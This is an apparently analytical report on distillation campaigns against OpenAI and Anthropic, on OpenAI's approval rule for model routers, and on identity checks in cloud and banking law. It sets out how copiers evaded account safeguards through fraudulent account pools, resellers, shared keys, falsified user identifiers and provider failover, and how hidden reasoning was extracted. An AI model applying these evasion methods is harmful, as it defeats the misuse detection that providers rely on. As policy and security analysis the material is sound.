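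OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes a campaign to extract protected reasoning, a model's internal record of how it works through a task. OpenAI hides this record because it can help others reproduce the model's abilities. The campaign began in the first week of July. On 24 and 25 July, the company saw 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 users. It then found similar requests across a cluster of more than 15,000 users, which it had shut down by 28 July, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*.

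OpenAI attributes a core part of the cluster to people associated with Moonshot, but it isn't sure that everyone involved belonged to one operation. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that the company did not give a success rate or say how many of the users had links to Moonshot.

### Why no single account looks unusual

Dividing the requests by the accounts gives the average use:

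16,000,000 ÷ 24,000 ≈ 670 exchanges per account at Anthropic

16,000 ÷ 4,000 = 4 requests per user at OpenAI

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers campaigns by seven Chinese developers since February, allows the same calculation for some of them:

| Campaign | Requests or exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, disclosed in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | 670 in total |
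| Xiaomi, over 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 13 a day |
| Moonshot, over ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 a day |
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million a day | Over 3,500 | 860 a day |
| OpenAI's July campaign, over two days | 16,000 | Over 4,000 users | 2 a day |

A coding agent sends a new request after almost every step, so one programmer could send 670 within days. Alibaba's 860 requests a day are far too many for someone to type by hand, but would be normal for an application with a few hundred customers. OpenAI counted only requests that fitted the extraction pattern, so the same users may have sent many others.

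The number of exchanges per account varied widely around these averages. Anthropic says Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts in the first campaign, which works out at an average of more than 3,400 exchanges per account.

The requests can look ordinary too. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt any business might send, which tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The prompt becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

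Limiting the use of each account would not have solved the problem. With a limit of 100 exchanges per account, the copiers would have needed 160,000 accounts instead of 24,000, which would have cost more but worked the same way. The sign-up check treated each account as a new customer, so it could not detect that one company was behind thousands of them. Anthropic found that fraudsters most often exploited its routes for educational users, security researchers and start-ups, and it has since tightened verification for those groups.

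### Linking the accounts

Developers can find such a group by looking for what supposedly unrelated customers have in common. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, sorts the clues into the content of the requests, the identity behind the account, the network the requests come from and the account's behaviour over time. Any one clue can have an innocent explanation. Two customers may share a network address because they work in the same building, but if they also share a payment card and send similar prompts at the same times, coincidence is unlikely.

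Anthropic said that DeepSeek's accounts had shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. It traced the accounts to individual researchers through request metadata, the technical details that accompany a request. The metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic compared MiniMax's activity with MiniMax's public product plans and caught the campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

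Most of these clues appear only after the accounts have been in use, so the group has usually collected some of the model's answers by the time the developer recognises it. Anthropic says it has become faster at recognising such groups. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, the company often bans accounts within two hours of a campaign's start, and its early evidence suggests that new safeguards have cut the amount of harvested data by 90% to 99%.

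Intermediaries make it harder to link a copier's accounts. If the copier spreads its requests over OpenAI's own API, Azure and Amazon's cloud, each company sees only some of them. Amazon also promises customers that it won't share their prompts and answers with the model's developer. A router may know which customer sent each request, but CNAS points out that the router has no obligation to tell the developer. OpenAI worked with outside providers to stop accounts that reached its models through their services, and it later required approval for routers.

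CNAS proposes that developers, cloud platforms and routers exchange hashes of suspicious prompts, so that they could spot the same copying campaign without showing each other what customers wrote. An ordinary hash changes completely when one word changes, so the companies would need a type that produces similar hashes for similar prompts. They would also need legal clarity, because they are unsure what US privacy and competition law allows them to share.

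### What resellers contribute

Anthropic says the three companies in its February report reached Claude through commercial resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. An investigator examining one account might therefore find a student's homework alongside part of a distillation campaign. The ordinary customers also help pay for the network, which supplies the copiers with replacement accounts.

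When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some accounts in that pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious traffic to an organisation and act against all of that organisation's accounts together, instead of banning them one by one.

Some resellers keep records of their customers' exchanges with AI models, and these records can be used as ready-made training data. Anthropic says the Chinese company SenseTime bought such records from data vendors. Buying records doesn't require a Claude account, so account checks can't prevent it. Anthropic also accuses MiniMax of running its own reseller through a shell company that offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

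According to Anthropic, Moonshot became an intermediary itself by secretly forwarding requests from users of its Kimi model to Claude. It showed the users Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. One user, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, submitted surveillance data about a person for analysis. That user had not tried to get around Anthropic's rules and presumably didn't know that Claude was answering.

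### Replies and outside evidence

None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the allegations. In July, Moonshot denied creating its Kimi K3 model through distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. That denial came before OpenAI's report and doesn't address whether people associated with Moonshot sent the requests.

Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* raises the possibility that OpenAI's models helped to train Kimi K3. The dates support Moonshot on this point, because it released K3 on 16 July, more than a week before the campaign peaked. Only the small amount of activity earlier in July could have contributed to that version.

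The US government has backed the general accusation. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the agencies said the campaigns had targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. But Anthropic and OpenAI share their findings with the authorities, so the advisory may rest partly on the same evidence.

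Independent security researchers had also found weaknesses in how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google protected their models' reasoning, and OpenAI confirmed the ones reported to it. This makes the July campaign more plausible, but it doesn't show who was behind it. Outsiders can't inspect the logs, so they have to rely on the developers for the account counts and attributions.

### A copy without the original's checks

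If a company distils Claude and releases the copy as an open-weight model, someone Anthropic has banned can run it without an Anthropic account. They may not need their own hardware. CNAS notes that the big American cloud platforms also offer open-weight models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, so a banned user could use a copy on the same platform that sells Claude.

The copy also lacks the classifiers that screen Claude's traffic. Whoever makes the copy could add safeguards, but Anthropic considers illicit copies unlikely to keep the protections.

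Copying a restricted tier directly is harder. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which only approved customers can use. Thousands of false accounts would stand out among so few customers. The copiers targeted public models instead, which could still provide an indirect way around the tiers. Anthropic says its own research shows that a distilled model can help with dangerous biology or cybersecurity tasks even when the harvested exchanges contain little about either subject, because general reasoning carries over. Filters on dangerous questions would then protect the original but only partly limit what a copy can learn. However, a copy would make the restriction on Mythos pointless only if it came close to Mythos in ability, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any has.

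Zhipu, a Chinese developer, tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable. According to Anthropic, Fable's safeguards degraded the attempt, and Zhipu's staff switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. In October The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. IBTimes UK says the claim rests largely on anonymous sources and that no public technical records confirm it.

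### Safety and commercial interest

Developers would want to stop copying even if it posed no danger to the public. They spend heavily on training, and a competitor that trains on their models' answers can sell similar abilities for less. OpenAI's services agreement generally forbids customers to use its models' outputs to build competing models. A European start-up with excellent safeguards would break that rule by building a competing model this way, just as a Chinese military supplier would.

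The accusation of theft is also open to the objection that AI developers trained their own models on much of the public internet. When Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model as intellectual property theft, The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* remarked on the irony of these companies complaining about data theft. Fortune (2026) questioned where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Even the US agencies' advisory called distillation itself a legitimate technique.

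Most of the campaigns Anthropic describes targeted coding, software tool use and long multi-step tasks, which are among the most valuable things it sells. The clearest safety concern is Zhipu's interest in cyberattack skills. Anthropic has also used its findings to argue for stricter limits on chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. These commercial and policy interests are a reason to want outside evidence of how much capability the copies gain, though they don't excuse the fraud or make the safety concern insincere.

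### How much ability a copy gains

Evidence on how much distillation improves a model is thin. According to CNAS, the research group Epoch AI made limited measurements of publicly available distilled models and found that distillation meaningfully improved scores on particular benchmarks. Anthropic says its research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but its report includes no scores.

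CNAS also points to the amount of data collected. It cites researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first report contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Epoch estimated that DeepSeek used only 6.4 billion tokens for the stage of R1's training in which the model learns to imitate good answers. CNAS concludes that, even divided among the three companies, the amount collected was larger than this "by orders of magnitude".

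If each company had taken an equal third, it would have collected about 8 to 21 times the R1 figure, closer to one order of magnitude. But the shares were far from equal. DeepSeek took less than 1% of the exchanges, or about 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens if its exchanges were of average length, which is less than the R1 dataset. MiniMax took about four fifths of the exchanges, a very large amount by this standard. However, the number of tokens doesn't measure how much a model learned from them, and the copiers used some of Claude's answers to grade or clean other data.

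A direct test would train the same model twice, with and without the copied answers. CNAS explains that outsiders have neither the original model nor the data, and that training at full scale could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models is also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming than in abstract puzzles, but this could be because they copied the easier skills or because their developers put more work into programming.

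CNAS considers it significant that companies in a fiercely competitive market keep investing in these campaigns. The investment suggests they expect a benefit, but it is weak evidence of a large one, because stolen cards and API keys make the models' answers cheap.

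## OpenAI's approval rule for model routers and gateways

A router can pass on requests to OpenAI from someone copying its models, a banned user or a company it would refuse as a customer. OpenAI published its first rule specifically for routers on 21 October 2026, three weeks after disclosing the July copying campaign, and the rule took effect on 20 November. Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026) credits the campaign with speeding up the change.

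### What changed on 20 November

The rule covers any "model-access intermediary platform" or other service that gives third parties direct model access. The clause in the usage policies doesn't mention routers, but EconoTimes reports that OpenAI gave model routers and AI gateways as examples. Applications that use a model only for their own features don't need approval but must still follow the other policies.

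Most of the October update restated older rules. OpenAI's *We're updating our Usage Policies* (2026) describes the changes on training competing models and on protecting children as clarifications, and the national security principles as existing ones. It doesn't describe the approval rule for intermediaries in either way. No earlier entry in the policies' changelog, which goes back to February 2021, mentions intermediaries.

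Routers had previously operated under OpenAI's general terms, which barred customers from reselling access to their accounts. Yet OpenAI openly worked with companies that did something similar. Cloudflare's *AI Gateway now gives you access to your favorite AI models* announced a partnership with OpenAI and four other AI providers. Cloudflare's customers could use more than 350 models and pay for them on their Cloudflare bill, without an account at each provider. Cloudflare presumably had OpenAI's permission in a contract, while a small router might have had only an API key and the standard terms.

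OpenAI says existing agreements continue to apply, including any express permissions in them, so a router whose contract already allows it to forward other people's requests may not need a new approval. These contracts are private, so outsiders can't tell how many established routers the rule affects.

### Matching safeguards and investigating misuse

OpenAI set out the duties of approved services in its announcement, not in its usage policies. These services must have safeguards consistent with OpenAI's standards, investigate violations and coordinate enforcement, according to Sina's short news summary, *OpenAI更新使用政策，模型路由器、AI网关提供访问权限前需经审批* (2026).

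The information a router's operator needs to match OpenAI's safeguards depends on the rule. A filter can recognise a request for bomb-making instructions from the text alone. But OpenAI also forbids customers to automate high-stakes decisions about employment or credit without human review. A request to score a job application looks the same whether a manager reads the score or a program sends a rejection, so the operator would have to ask the customer how it uses the score. Police work also needs OpenAI's approval, so the operator would have to know whether a customer is a police force or a contractor working for one.

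OpenAI could test a router's filters by opening an account under another name and sending forbidden requests. But the results would be hard to interpret, because OpenAI's own model would refuse many of the requests even if the router had no filters. To check how the router registers customers, keeps records and trains staff, OpenAI would need documents or an audit, and the published accounts of the rule mention neither.

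Investigating a violation requires more information about users. Suppose OpenAI warns a router about requests for help with growing a dangerous virus. The router finds that the requests were made with the API key of a coding assistant that has 50,000 users. It can ask the assistant's maker who sent them, but the maker doesn't need OpenAI's approval and may not have kept useful records. The router would have to require the maker to keep those records as part of their contract.

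OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) already make customers responsible for ensuring that their end users follow the API documentation. This gives OpenAI grounds to act against a router when a user violates the documentation, but it doesn't help the company identify that user.

OpenAI can see whether the suspicious requests stop, but not whether anyone investigated them. A router could block the key, report that it had dealt with the problem and let the same user return under another key. When OpenAI retains no text, it depends even more on the router's account. Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's system for finding patterns of misuse without reading customers' content, lets customers use their own records to appeal a decision or explain legitimate activity, according to Help Net Security. A router with an interest in keeping a user would then supply the evidence in that user's defence.

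### One abuser among 1,000 users

Suppose 1,000 people use a router that sends all their requests with one API key, and one of them repeatedly asks how to make a toxin. Without safety identifiers, OpenAI must cut off everyone or no one. With them it can block one person, but only if the router assigns the codes properly:

| What the router sends | What OpenAI sees | What blocking the key or code does |
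|---|---|---|
| No code | One customer | Stops all 1,000 people |
| One code per account | 1,000 users | Stops the abuser until she opens another account |
| One code per verified person | 1,000 users | Stops the abuser even if she opens another account |
| Ten codes, each shared by 100 people | Ten users | Stops the abuser and 99 others |
| A new code with every request | A new user each time | Stops nobody |

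With one code per account, a blocked user can return by registering a new e-mail address. OpenAI has more ways to stop this when it deals with users directly. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes banning a user's other accounts and trying to detect new ones. When a user comes through a router, OpenAI doesn't normally have their e-mail address, payment details or network address. The router may have all three, so it is better placed to recognise a returning user.

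The router could make returning harder by tying each code to a phone number or payment card instead of an e-mail address. A government ID would be even harder to replace. Each of these requirements would also make registration more difficult for the other 999 users, some of whom may switch to a router that requires less information.

A router could also send made-up identifiers that don't match individual users. It might do this by accident, if its software creates a new identifier for each session, or deliberately, to protect a profitable customer. OpenAI can't trace an identifier back to a person, but it can look for unlikely patterns. A million identifiers that each appear only once probably don't represent a million people. Software often resends the earlier part of a conversation with each new question, so OpenAI might also notice the same conversation under two identifiers.

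A more careful router could divide one heavy user's requests among 20 codes and keep using the same 20 for months. These would look like 20 ordinary users to OpenAI. OpenAI could only discover the deception by comparing the codes with the router's registration records, which the router could also falsify.

To make identifiers useful, even an honest router must send the same one separately with requests for text, images and live speech, because OpenAI says they do not carry over between its APIs. The only current reason the documentation gives for restricting an identifier is suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, although OpenAI warns that its criteria may change. Identifiers were still optional on 23 November, three days after the approval rule took effect, though OpenAI may have required them of approved routers in private agreements.

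### Whether a ban follows the user to another service

News reports differ on what coordinated enforcement means. According to EconoTimes, partners must "align enforcement across their services", which could mean only that a router applies each ban to all of its own products. Huxiu interprets the duty to mean that a user banned by one router cannot use OpenAI's models through another. The shorter reports don't confirm this broader reading.

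A ban works at two routers only if the user can be identified as the same person at both. OpenAI lets a router make its user codes from either an e-mail address or an internal account number. If one router uses a person's e-mail address and the other uses their account number, the two codes will not match. OpenAI can then block that person at the first router without knowing that they also use the second.

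The routers could agree to hash e-mail addresses in the same way, which would give Anna the same code at both. But this would weaken her privacy, because anyone with a list of blocked codes could hash known addresses and look for matches. It also wouldn't stop Anna from using a different address at the second router. A shared list based on ID documents would be harder to evade, but routers would have to collect those documents from everyone.

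Sharing bans would also make mistakes more harmful. If one router wrongly reports Anna, she could lose access to OpenAI's models everywhere, and OpenAI can't currently unblock an individual code. People who use OpenAI directly can appeal to it, but someone using a router may not know whether OpenAI or the router blocked her, because OpenAI sends its notices to the router. Huxiu reports that OpenAI promised consistent, proportionate decisions based on documented conduct and risk. OpenAI also said it would reconsider restrictions after meaningful changes in conduct, commitments or safeguards, but didn't detail the procedure.

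Automatic switching between providers could undermine a ban even at a single router. If OpenAI rejects a blocked code, the router's software might treat the error as a technical failure and send the request to the same OpenAI model on Microsoft's Azure. To enforce the ban, the software would have to distinguish it from an outage and stop the request on every route to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could test this by opening an account, blocking its code, and checking whether the router still returned answers.

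### A router that buys through a cloud platform

Fu Sheng, the head of the Chinese software company Cheetah Mobile, announced the router EasyRouter on 1 May 2026. It offers more than 40 models, including GPT and Claude, at 15% below the usual price. Fu says it has official connections to the developers, is a certified partner of Google Cloud and AWS, and gets discounts from its suppliers. Huxiu says EasyRouter may get some models through Bedrock or Azure, but argues that OpenAI could still require it to apply for approval.

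The rule's wording supports Huxiu, because it applies to any company that gives third parties direct access, regardless of where the company buys that access. Enforcing the rule is harder, because if EasyRouter buys GPT from Amazon, OpenAI may not know that EasyRouter is the customer, let alone who its users are. OpenAI could buy a small amount of access from EasyRouter and send a distinctive request, but only Amazon might be able to find that request in its traffic. OpenAI would then have to ask Amazon to stop supplying EasyRouter.

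Bedrock and Azure give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models. The rule's literal wording covers them too, although their existing agreements with OpenAI probably contain the necessary permission. It is less clear whether that permission also covers a cloud customer that runs a router. If it does, a router that OpenAI refuses could keep operating by moving to a cloud platform. Otherwise, the platforms need a way to find routers among their customers. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft appears to have announced a requirement for routers since the rule took effect.

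### OpenRouter and b.ai

OpenRouter is probably one of the easier cases because it operates openly and has some payment information from customers, who pay in advance. Huxiu considers it the best placed of the routers to pass OpenAI's review. OpenRouter already has an optional field for user identifiers that it could use to tell users apart, though it might have to make the field compulsory.

Many of OpenRouter's customers may be application makers with their own users. OpenRouter can give each of these customers a code, but blocking that code would block every user of the application. To block one person, OpenRouter needs the application maker to send a separate code for that person. OpenRouter could require this, but it might lose some customers to a router with fewer conditions.

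The service b.ai is harder to reconcile with the rule. Justin Sun, the founder of the blockchain company Tron, launched it on 1 May 2026 and promoted its blockchain log-ins and anonymous payment. Within a week he claimed 1.7 million registered users. According to Huxiu, the number had passed 2 million by early July, and the service handled up to 18.69 billion tokens in a day. These figures don't show how many people used it, since one person could register several times, perhaps to collect the 500,000 points b.ai gave each new user.

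A safety identifier doesn't need to include a user's name, so b.ai could create one from the blockchain address, or wallet, that the user logs in with. Huxiu therefore goes a little too far in arguing that anonymity and accountability are in direct conflict, so b.ai must either change substantially or give up OpenAI's models.

The larger problem is that a new wallet costs almost nothing, so a blocked user could return within minutes and might even receive another 500,000 points. To make this harder, b.ai could require a deposit that users lose if they break the rules, or limit GPT to wallets with a long history. An attacker with enough money could still buy or prepare several wallets in advance. If OpenAI wants partners to identify a person after serious misuse, b.ai would have to abandon anonymous accounts, at least for GPT.

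Huxiu also mentions sellers on the Chinese marketplace Xianyu who offer unlimited monthly access for 44.9 yuan. They depend on pools of accounts that already break OpenAI's rules, so they are unlikely to apply for approval and disclose where the accounts came from. The approval rule can make the open part of the market safer without stopping these sellers. It might also bring them new customers if legitimate routers begin to ask more questions.

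### Approvals and missing criteria

OpenAI does not appear to have named any router or gateway that it has approved or refused since 20 November. Without a public list, a customer choosing a router has to rely on the operator's own claim to be approved, as does a cloud platform deciding whether to sell to that operator.

The company has also not published a standard for the review. Its usage policies list factors it considers when granting exceptions for prohibited uses, including the partner's identity, safeguards and commitments. OpenAI may assess routers similarly, but it doesn't say so. The service terms it updated on 13 November contain no section on intermediaries.

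Router operators therefore don't know whether they must check IDs, require identifiers or keep the text of requests, which could conflict with privacy promises to their own customers. They also can't tell whether they may serve countries or owners that OpenAI would refuse to serve directly. Anthropic's November rule at least states which owners it excludes, though resellers may struggle to apply it.

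OpenAI hasn't said how long a review takes or whether a router may keep operating while it waits. The rule took effect 30 days after publication, which was little time for a router that had to change its registration system and its contracts with application makers. Keeping the approval standard secret makes it harder for dishonest applicants to prepare their answers, but OpenAI could still publish the basic requirements and keep its detection methods confidential.

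### Safety, revenue and the advantage of large routers

According to EconoTimes, OpenAI says the rule is meant to keep safeguards consistent across the services people use to reach its models. Distillation raises the same concern, since a router's customers could use the models' answers to train copies that lack those safeguards.

Some protections against copying don't need routers' cooperation. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal test in which automated attackers tried to extract the hidden reasoning a model had produced for an earlier request. Their average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. If this result holds outside the test, the newer model's hidden reasoning is much harder to extract through any service. But copiers can still collect the model's visible answers,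 and a router that knows its customers could help identify those copiers.

According to Huxiu, the rule protects OpenAI's revenue, because routers supplied by account pools sell access cheaply and take business from the company. Approval also gives OpenAI influence over routers' prices, customer information and safety standards. Huxiu suggests that OpenAI may prefer approving routers to banning them because they handle small, risky accounts on its behalf and bring in customers it can't easily reach.

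The argument about cheap access explains only part of the rule. The cheapest sellers mostly use stolen, shared or improperly registered accounts, which OpenAI could close under its existing terms. Approval adds more control over legitimate routers, and OpenRouter, the best known of them, doesn't undercut OpenAI's prices. If OpenAI has a commercial motive for controlling OpenRouter, the motive is more likely that OpenRouter makes it easy to switch to a competitor's model.

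The approval rule could benefit large routers, whatever OpenAI's motive is. If matching OpenAI's safeguards cost $500,000 a year in staff and software, that would be about 1% of OpenRouter's annualised revenue of $50 million, but half the revenue of a router that earns $1 million. The smaller company might close or stop offering GPT even if its users caused no more harm than OpenRouter's. Huxiu therefore expects approval to protect established routers from new competitors.

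OpenAI could reduce this advantage by accepting simpler controls from routers with few users or by providing tools for registration and investigations. If its concern is mainly safety, a router should face similar requirements whether it buys directly from OpenAI or through Amazon, because its users can ask the same questions either way. The commercial explanation would be much stronger if OpenAI approved routers that agreed to favour its models and refused equally careful ones that did not.

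## Customer identification by resellers in cloud and banking law

OpenAI enforces its approval rule for routers through contracts, so it can do little more than end a router's access or sue. A government can legally require intermediaries to identify their customers and fine those that don't. The US Commerce Department proposed such a requirement for cloud computing in January 2024, and banks have had one for decades.

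### The Commerce Department's proposal

The proposal concerns infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which a company rents out servers, storage or networks and customers choose what software to run on them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) explains that foreign hackers rent American servers, attack from them and quickly move to new ones. If the hackers rent through a foreign reseller that keeps no record of its customers, US investigators can't identify them.

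Each US provider would have to run a written customer identification programme. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would collect the customer's name, address, means of payment, e-mail address, phone number and the IP addresses used to access the account. It would use documents or other evidence to form a "reasonable belief" about the customer's identity. It would keep these records for two years after the account was closed or last used.

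If the customer was a company, the provider would also have to identify its beneficial owners, meaning individuals who exercise substantial control over it or hold at least 25% of it. In the earlier Straits Software example, the provider would have to identify the investor with an indirect 48% stake, because she controls the company through Harbour Holdings. Anthropic would refuse Straits as a customer, but under the Commerce proposal a provider could accept the company once it had identified her. The Commerce Secretary could separately ban or restrict accounts for particular foreigners, or for all customers in a country, after finding that they used American servers for cyberattacks.

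A customer would be exempt if it and all its beneficial owners were US persons, a term that here includes anyone located in the United States. An engineer in Ohio on a temporary visa would therefore need no check, although the June 2026 directive on Fable 5 would have excluded them. A check would still be required for a Delaware shell company with an owner in Shanghai.

Providers could also apply for an exemption from the identity checks if they had a good programme for detecting and stopping abuse. The Department would consider how well a provider oversaw its resellers and whether it cooperated with law enforcement. An exempt provider could in effect replace checks before access with monitoring afterwards.

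### Resellers, training reports and penalties

American resellers would count as providers and have the same duties, though they could adopt their supplier's identification programme by agreement. The rule would cover foreign resellers through their American suppliers, which would have to make sure that each foreign reseller had a written programme, give it to the Department within ten days of a request and certify the programme every year. If evidence showed that a reseller wasn't checking its customers, the supplier would have to take steps to close the reseller's account. The supplier would have to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem.

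Under the proposal, a supplier that deliberately avoids learning the facts can count as knowing them. Without this provision, a cloud platform may find it convenient not to ask what a profitable reseller does.

The text is less clear about a second foreign reseller further down the chain. One paragraph requires foreign resellers to verify customers, keep records and review them, but doesn't mention supervising resellers of their own. Another paragraph also refers to the clause on supervising resellers, but that clause is addressed to US providers.

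Providers would also have to report when a foreign customer used their servers to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. They would have 15 days to report who the customer was, how much computation the training needed, when it would start and finish, and how the customer would protect the finished model from theft. Foreign resellers would send the same information to their American supplier, which would pass it on.

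The civil penalty for each violation could reach the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. For a $2 million resale contract, the maximum would be $4 million. Someone who wilfully broke the rules could be fined up to $1 million and imprisoned for up to 20 years. By comparison, the earlier OpenAI terms normally limit a customer's liability to what it paid over the previous 12 months.

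Industry groups opposed the plan. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns" about its effects on businesses, internet users' privacy and national security. The Record reported that cloud companies had already complained about the cost and argued that skilled attackers would pass the checks with fake IDs. Resellers of Claude have shown that people can get past such checks. But fake IDs cost money, and even a check that stops only careless attackers leaves fewer attackers to investigate.

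### What became of it

The Department does not appear to have issued a final rule by the end of November 2026. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the proposal as not enacted, but its summary is based on a copy from March 2025.

Part of the proposal has also lost its legal basis. The duties concerning foreign resellers and AI training came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The duty to identify direct foreign customers came from an order Trump signed in January 2021, which the revocation did not affect. The Department could therefore still finish that part, but would need another legal basis for the duties on foreign resellers.

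The proposal is easily confused with the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 rule on exports of advanced chips and AI models. According to a 2026 decision by GAO, Congress's audit office, titled *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule and planned to rescind it. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded that once the rule was rescinded, no US export control would restrict renting out cloud computing.

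Kharon reports that the Department issued an advisory warning that cloud services may need a licence if the provider knows that a Chinese-headquartered company's AI work is linked to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. As Kharon describes it, the advisory depends on what a provider knows from public information or its customers, and doesn't place a general duty on providers to identify their customers.

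### Whether the proposal would cover model access

A company that sells only access to a finished model would probably fall outside the proposal, because the definition of IaaS requires that customers can "deploy and run software that is not predefined". Someone who sends questions to Claude or GPT uses a program that Anthropic or OpenAI has already chosen and installed.

The Department did intend the definition to be broad. It said the rule would cover proxy services, which forward internet traffic, and a model router also forwards requests. A regulator could use that example to argue for including routers, but would still have to identify software that a router's customers run on its servers. The case for coverage would be stronger for a service that lets customers run their own code alongside the model or install a model they trained themselves.

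Even a foreign router that bought GPT through Amazon's Bedrock would probably not have to identify its users. Amazon would have to identify the router, because the same Amazon account can also rent servers. But the router would be selling a model's answers, not servers, so it wouldn't count as a foreign reseller of infrastructure. The legal duty to identify customers would stop at the router, and Amazon and OpenAI already can't see who the router's users are.

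### Why training is easier to spot than a request

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had proposed identity checks for computing power a few months earlier, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They wanted the US government to set a computing threshold that only developers of the most advanced models would exceed. Cloud providers would check customers above it, keep records and report high-risk customers. The Commerce proposal has a threshold only for its training reports, and its identity checks apply to foreign customers of any size.

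Egan and Heim pointed out that a provider can limit how much computing power a customer rents and cut off access at any time, whereas a government has little control over a chip once it has been exported. The approach relies on the enormous scale of training. Biden's order used a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. A modern AI chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second, perhaps 40% of which are useful in practice, so a cluster of 10,000 chips would need:

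10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 25 million seconds, or about 290 days

The provider can hardly overlook such a customer. It has to reserve the chips, connect them and send a very large bill. A request to a finished model is tiny by comparison. If the model uses 100 billion parameters and does two calculations with each parameter for every token, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes:

2 × 100 billion × 1,000 = 2 × 10¹⁴ calculations

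One of those chips could do this in half a second. The training run used as much computing power as 500 billion such answers. A question about making a toxin uses no more computing power than a harmless one, so a provider can't identify dangerous requests by how much computing power they use.

Much of the distillation described earlier would also fall below the threshold. DeepSeek's R1 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, and training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token. One pass through the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimated for the imitation stage would therefore take about 1.4 × 10²¹ calculations, which is about one seventy-thousandth of the threshold. A company that rented chips only for this stage would not trigger a report.

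### When a bank may rely on another firm's checks

Banks often receive customers through other companies, such as brokers or foreign banks, and repeating every check would waste effort. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, allows countries to let banks rely on these companies to identify the customer, find its beneficial owner and establish what the account is for.

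FATF's Recommendation 17 sets conditions for banks that rely on another firm to check their customers. The bank must obtain the customer's information immediately and make sure it can get copies of the documents without delay. It must also satisfy itself that the other firm is supervised and has its own measures for checking customers and keeping records. Countries have to consider the level of risk in the place where that firm is based. The bank remains ultimately responsible for the checks and must still monitor the account itself.

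OpenAI could not rely on a typical router under these conditions, even if the router agreed to hand over its users' details and copies of their ID documents, because no public authority supervises how the router checks its customers. OpenAI could audit the router itself, but it would lack a supervisor's legal powers.

The rule also discourages careless reliance. If a broker accepts a forged passport, the bank isn't excused before its regulator merely because identification was the broker's job. OpenAI and Anthropic may suffer commercially or politically when a reseller's customer misuses a model, but neither faces a comparable legal duty to know who that customer is.

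### Nested accounts

Banking has an equivalent of the pooled account. A small bank in Central Asia may have no account with an American bank, so it sends dollar payments through a larger bank in Dubai that does. The American bank is the Dubai bank's correspondent, and the small bank's use of the account is "nested" inside that relationship. When a clothing importer pays a supplier through the small bank, there are two banks between the importer and the American bank.

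The American bank doesn't have to identify the importer as if she were its own customer. FATF's standards instead require it to understand the Dubai bank's business, assess its controls and get senior management's approval before opening the account. For certain higher-risk foreign banks, US rules also require the American bank to find out whether other foreign banks use the account, and to take reasonable steps to assess the risks those banks pose.

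A cross-border payment normally carries the names of the payer and the recipient, unlike an ordinary request to an AI model. The American bank can compare these names with sanctions lists and notice when the same unknown company keeps appearing. A shell company can still hide the real payer, but the bank has more identifying information than OpenAI has about the users of a pooled account.

### Danske Bank's Estonian branch

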